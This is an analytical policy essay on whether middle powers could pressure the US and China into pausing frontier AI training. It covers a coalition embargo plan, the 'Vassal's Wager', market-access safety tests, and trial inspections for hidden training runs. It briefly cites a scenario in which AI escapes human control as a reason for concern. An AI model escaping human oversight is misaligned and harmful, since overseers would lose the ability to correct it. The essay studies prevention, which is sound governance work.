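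The AI draft is fairer to India than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the same training limits would apply to everyone. But the US and China would keep the powerful models they had already trained, and only they would have votes, so India could see the draft as another unequal bargain. Giving India access to those models, adapted to Indian languages and running in India, would address part of the complaint, and a seat on the Council would address more of it.

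Trade gives the founders some leverage, because India exports more than $200 billion of software and related services a year, mostly to rich countries. Indian companies that relied on home-grown models could lose many of those contracts under a ban on AI services from outside states. Their American customers would also suffer and would probably lobby for exceptions. India might also expect to get better terms by waiting, as it eventually did from the nuclear suppliers, so the founders would have to set a deadline for their best offer and keep to it.

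## Could a group of other countries impose a pause without the US and China?

A coalition of other countries probably couldn't force the US or China to stop training frontier AI. It would have a better chance of making American companies accept safety tests as a condition for selling in its members' markets. It might help most by drafting rules and trying out inspections, so that a pause could start quickly if the US and China ever wanted one.

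### A coalition against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for forcing a halt is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues released in late 2025. They wrote it for ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company in London.

Members would follow rules on training, chips and research like those in Articles IV to IX of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. That draft starts with the US and China, whereas in this plan other countries adopt the rules first and pressure those two until they join. This changes the meaning of some rules, such as Article I, which allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A coalition that copied this article without the US and China would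 be declaring most of the world's AI chips illegitimate.

The members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties would then increase with the danger of a country's research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally total economic isolation. The agreement would attach each penalty to a red line in advance. For example, members might impose sanctions when a country began a training run above an agreed size, and an embargo when its AI systems were doing most of the research on their successors. All members would act at the same time, so that the target couldn't single out whoever moved first. In an extreme case, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

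The agreement would take effect when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, countries would not have to confront anyone to show that they were willing to join.

The population threshold would be hard to reach without India. The EU and India together would just meet both thresholds, with roughly 22% of world GDP and 23% of the population. Without India, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would have about 30% of GDP but only 9% of the population. Adding Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria would raise their share of the population to about 18%, which still isn't enough. India didn't sign even the non-binding September call at its launch.

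Each new member of the coalition would put the countries outside it at a greater disadvantage, much as in Nordhaus's climate club. Eventually either the US or China could badly weaken the other by joining, so neither would want to be the only one left outside.

### The Vassal's Wager

A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, explains why these countries might take such a risk. It describes a race to superintelligence that ends with one country dominating all the others, AI escaping human control, or a major war after a losing country attacks the leader. Middle powers have little chance of winning the race, and none of them could stop it alone. They could ally with one superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. Even then, its allies would have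 no defence if it ignored their sovereignty.

Suppose an American ally gives the US a 60% chance of getting there first, an 80% chance of keeping control, a 90% chance of avoiding a major war and an 80% chance of treating its allies well afterwards. The wager then pays off with a probability of

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.35.

These odds are poor, but the coalition has to offer better ones. If a failed attempt to stop the US would halve the chance of good treatment, the ally's odds after a failure would be only about 17%. The coalition would then need at least a 21% chance of success to be the better choice. If the ally trusted Washington more, and put the chance of control at 99% and of good treatment at 95%, the coalition would need a 34% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a frightened government would want some reason to think the plan could work. The comparison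 is also between having the coalition and having none. A single country's membership would change the coalition's chances much less, so each government might prefer to let others take the risk.

Some governments also see allying with one superpower as a reasonable bargain. The London think tank Chatham House describes a strategy in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. A government that expects AI to be valuable but not catastrophic may consider this much safer than an embargo against its main ally.

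### Would enough governments share the fear?

Some legislators support a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 British politicians have asked the prime minister to lead an international agreement on one, according to Amadori. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 Canadian members of parliament and senators support a similar campaign. That is about 7% of the two houses. The Canadians want their government to negotiate a ban under a "trust but verify" regime, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. Signing such a statement is much easier than voting for sanctions against the US.

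Governments have been more cautious. At a meeting on AI safety in Ottawa in June 2026, an unnamed policy adviser said that if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the leverage, and the adviser wanted a coalition for that reason. But BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, which covers the meeting, also says that Carney had reportedly agreed that the US could lead a coalition on AI risks, which is closer to accepting the Vassal's Wager than to rejecting it.

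These countries may fear being left behind more than they fear the technology. According to Chatham House, worries about access to frontier AI have made them less willing to accept strict rules. Anton Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is improving, so they may not take warnings about superintelligence seriously until late. Perceptions also differ between richer and poorer countries, as Goldberg discusses with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. This difference is a particular problem for a coalition that needs to include a fifth of the world's population.

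The plan also needs a country willing to go first. Alfour has written that he finds it hard to imagine a single country doing this now, although he thinks it would have been conceivable in the past.

If a serious accident or a sudden jump in capabilities frightened many governments at once, they might change their minds quickly. But the companion paper warns that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage as companies in the US and China automate large parts of the economy. So the coalition needs the scare to come while other countries' goods and workers still matter to the US and China.

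### Would the measures hurt the US or China enough?

A full trade embargo would be expensive for either the US or China. The US exports goods and services worth about 11% of its GDP, and roughly half go to the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. The same buyers take nearly a third of China's goods exports, and those purchases are worth about 6% of Chinese GDP. Exporters would find some other customers, so the losses would be smaller than these figures suggest, but either government would normally try hard to avoid them.

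However, a government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it could control the result, might accept the loss of several per cent of GDP, as a critic of the plan objected in an online discussion. One of the plan's writers replied that the plan included a right of self-defence for this reason, and that economic measures might at least slow the superpowers and give other countries time to strengthen their military deterrence.

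The chip supply chain would give the coalition its strongest economic leverage, but perhaps not for long. The plan predicts that the US and China will each build a complete supply chain at home within a few years.

Military deterrence is even less convincing. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre in Texas would not be credible, and Britain depends on American missiles. The plan itself describes nuclear red lines as unreliable, because a government can't easily define them or carry out the threat in small steps. A cyberattack on an American training cluster is more plausible, but it could delay training only briefly and permanently turn the US against the coalition.

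The coalition would also have to restrict the US and China at the same time. If it restricted only the US, China might overtake the US, and the American government would have a strong argument for ignoring the coalition. If it restricted both, its members would be in a trade war with the world's two largest economies, including China, which refines most of the world's rare earths.

### Pressure on one member at a time

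The same critic raised what is probably the plan's worst problem. The US can threaten or reward one member at a time until enough of them leave, so it doesn't need to defeat the whole coalition. The plan's writer conceded that the first version didn't address this, for lack of time, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect.

Recent events support the critic. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a planned tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A month afterwards, the much larger EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports without retaliating, though it kept its digital laws. ECFR says the US has also used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Japan and the Netherlands joined the American chip controls of 2022 unwillingly, according to The Cairo Review's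 *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

Canada is an extreme example of how unequal the pressure can be. In 2024 its exports to the US were worth about a fifth of its GDP, while American exports to Canada were worth about 1.5% of American GDP. A trade war could therefore cause a national crisis in Canada while doing little harm to the US.

Other members could cover part of the damage. If American retaliation cost Canada 5% of its GDP, or about $110 billion a year, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India could compensate it for about 0.3% of their combined GDP. They could afford that, but they would have to agree on the payments before the US retaliated, and the US might retaliate against several of them at once. Money also couldn't replace the American troops in South Korea or the American nuclear guarantee to Japan.

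Heavy penalties for leaving would let a minister tell Washington that defection would cost more than American tariffs, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join. If South Korea left under American pressure, the remaining members would have to sanction a friendly country while already in a trade war, and would lose Korean memory chips. They might prefer to let it leave unpunished, as Barrett's work on treaties would predict.

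The plan's writer accepted that it would work only if governments deeply believed in the danger. Leaders who thought that even the best outcome was American domination would be hard to buy off. Few governments seem to think this today, and the closest American allies are probably among the least likely to.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht criticises the plan more broadly. He praises its honesty about what it would take to stop American development from outside, but calls it an all-in strategy with no way to back out and large rewards for members that defect. He thinks publicly trying to constrain the US through other countries' laws has already made treaties harder to get. He acknowledges that countries with leverage over the chip supply chain might become desperate enough to try to halt AI development if the next few years went badly for them, though he considers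 this economically suicidal.

Most other writers on the subject want to use the same leverage for something else. Brookings recommends that middle powers seek bargaining power without confronting either superpower. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, recommends that they insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. A government that threatened to withhold chips unless it got access to the best models could hardly use the same threat to stop anyone from building them.

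### Safety tests as a condition for market access

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose a milder kind of pressure. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members would act as one market, requiring AI companies that sell there to let testers examine their models before release and to accept independent audits. The countries would also share test facilities, set up a common system for reporting incidents, and agree on red lines for frontier development before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have now endorsed the September call, up from 22 at its launch, so there may be enough interest to start talks.

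A similar proposal had appeared in February in a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The columnist also wanted to make access to schools, hospitals, courts and power grids depend on safety commitments. That could be easier to enforce than a condition on all sales, because governments run or regulate most of these customers and could change their purchasing rules.

The strength of the threat depends on how much AI companies earn in these countries. Revenue figures by country are scarce for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the best guide is the accounts of older technology companies. In 2024 Alphabet earned 49% of its revenue in the US, 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 16% in Asia and the Pacific, and 6% in the rest of the Americas. Microsoft also earns about half its revenue outside the US. If AI sales follow the same pattern, LaForge and Orr's countries would account for perhaps 25–30% of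 them, and adding Britain, Canada and Australia would raise this to 35–40%. The true share could be lower if American businesses have been quicker to buy AI, so anything from 20% to 40% seems plausible.

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that earned 30% of it in these countries would have $15 billion a year at stake. Tests and audits costing $100 million a year would take less than 1% of that, so the company would have good reason to comply. Companies would usually have little reason to develop a separate model for these countries, so tests there could improve the model that everyone uses. Leicht accepts this point about market rules in general but doubts that governments can still use such rules against the US.

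A demand to stop training would be very different. A company whose revenue doubled every year would make up for the loss of 30% of it in

ln(1 / 0.7) / ln 2 = 0.51 years,

or about six months. It would therefore rather lose these markets than accept a halt of several years, as long as it could continue to grow elsewhere. Like the EU's AI Act, the condition would also have little hold over a developer that kept its best model for internal use.

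Companies have reacted to market rules in different ways. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there and restored it about four weeks later with an age check and new privacy options. Meta kept some of its 2024 Llama models out of the EU, blaming uncertainty about European regulation. Companies can also ask Washington for help, and Leicht expects them to do so whenever a European rule becomes too burdensome. The case of Canada's digital tax suggests that such requests can work quickly.

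Washington can restrict access too. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to end all foreign access to its models Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company announced that it was extending Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). According to an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. If that is right, cutting off foreign users also caused problems for Americans. But the episode shows why another government might hesitate to threaten a ban on US models that its own banks and hospitals rely on.

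Whether a bloc of countries could credibly threaten to ban AI companies' models depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheaper alternatives. If the gap is small, members can switch to open-weight models, and their threat is credible. *Digital swing states*, published in the Hindustan Times, argues that such a bloc would be "too large to browbeat". If the gap is large, a ban would hurt members more than the companies. The gap might grow during a US-China race, which would weaken the threat just as the danger increased.

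The evidence for conditional market access is fairly good if the condition is testing, reporting or auditing. The EU already has such powers over models on its market, and companies have accepted comparable demands elsewhere. Nobody has shown that a group of countries can keep such rules in place after the US government objects strongly. A sensible group would begin with tests that American companies already allow voluntarily, since the US government would find it harder to call these an attack on American industry.

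### Preparing terms for a later pause

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University in Australia, thinks that countries outside the AI race can offer rules but can't enforce them. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he recommends borrowing red lines, thresholds and crisis channels from nuclear arms control. He doesn't expect a pause to last, because each side would have to trust that the other was holding back. Middle powers could still draft standards that the two rivals wouldn't propose to each other, and suggest neutral wording that both could accept without seeming to concede.

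He overstates the difficulty of checking, since a large training run needs a data centre full of chips that inspectors can count. He is more persuasive when he argues that the easiest agreements are rules each side would benefit from anyway, such as keeping a human in charge of lethal force and setting up a direct line for AI-related military alerts. A pause would meet that condition only if both leaders thought their own programmes were dangerous. Third countries can draft the terms of a pause, but they can't give the two leaders a motive to agree to it.

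That motive could appear suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If an AI system caused a disaster, the US and China might agree to a halt within days, then spend months arguing about what counts as a training run and who may inspect it. Having an agreement already drafted and inspectors already trained could save much of that time.

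Third countries did such preparation for a nuclear test ban, and it was useful once the superpowers wanted an agreement but couldn't make them want one. In 1976, a Swedish initiative led to an international group of scientists who spent two decades studying how to detect underground nuclear tests. They ran several worldwide trials, and their system became the basis for monitoring under the 1996 test ban. In 1986, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help verify a halt to American and Soviet tests. The Soviet Union, which had stopped testing on its own, was interested, but the Reagan administration refused.

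Dialogue can also begin before there is trust. Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, cites Reagan and Gorbachev, who met in Geneva in 1985 without reaching any major agreement. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. But he warns that the incentives to cooperate on AI have weakened, so the comparison may be too hopeful.

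Britain, France and Canada could start by inspecting one another's AI data centres. One team would hide small training runs among ordinary customers' work, and another would try to find them from chip counts, power records and network traffic. To claim with 95% confidence that they could catch at least nine out of ten hidden runs, the inspectors would need to find all of the first 29, because inspectors with only a 90% success rate would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047). The countries could publish their methods and failures, and invite American and Chinese observers.

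This would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to defy the US. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with a budget of about $10 million, describes middle powers as possible neutral parties for verifying agreements. It also cites the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda on AI safety that brought together American and Chinese scientists. Singapore might therefore be a better host for the trials than Britain. Britain could offer its testers and its G20 presidency, though *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) says Britain will need both the US and China on board.

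Amadori also thinks smaller countries could start negotiations that the US would later take over. This is much more plausible than his coalition's embargo. Countries that had helped write the rules and already allowed inspections at home would also have fewer reasons to stay out of a pause. However, the work has to start well before a crisis, and governments could easily hold more conferences without inspecting any data centres.
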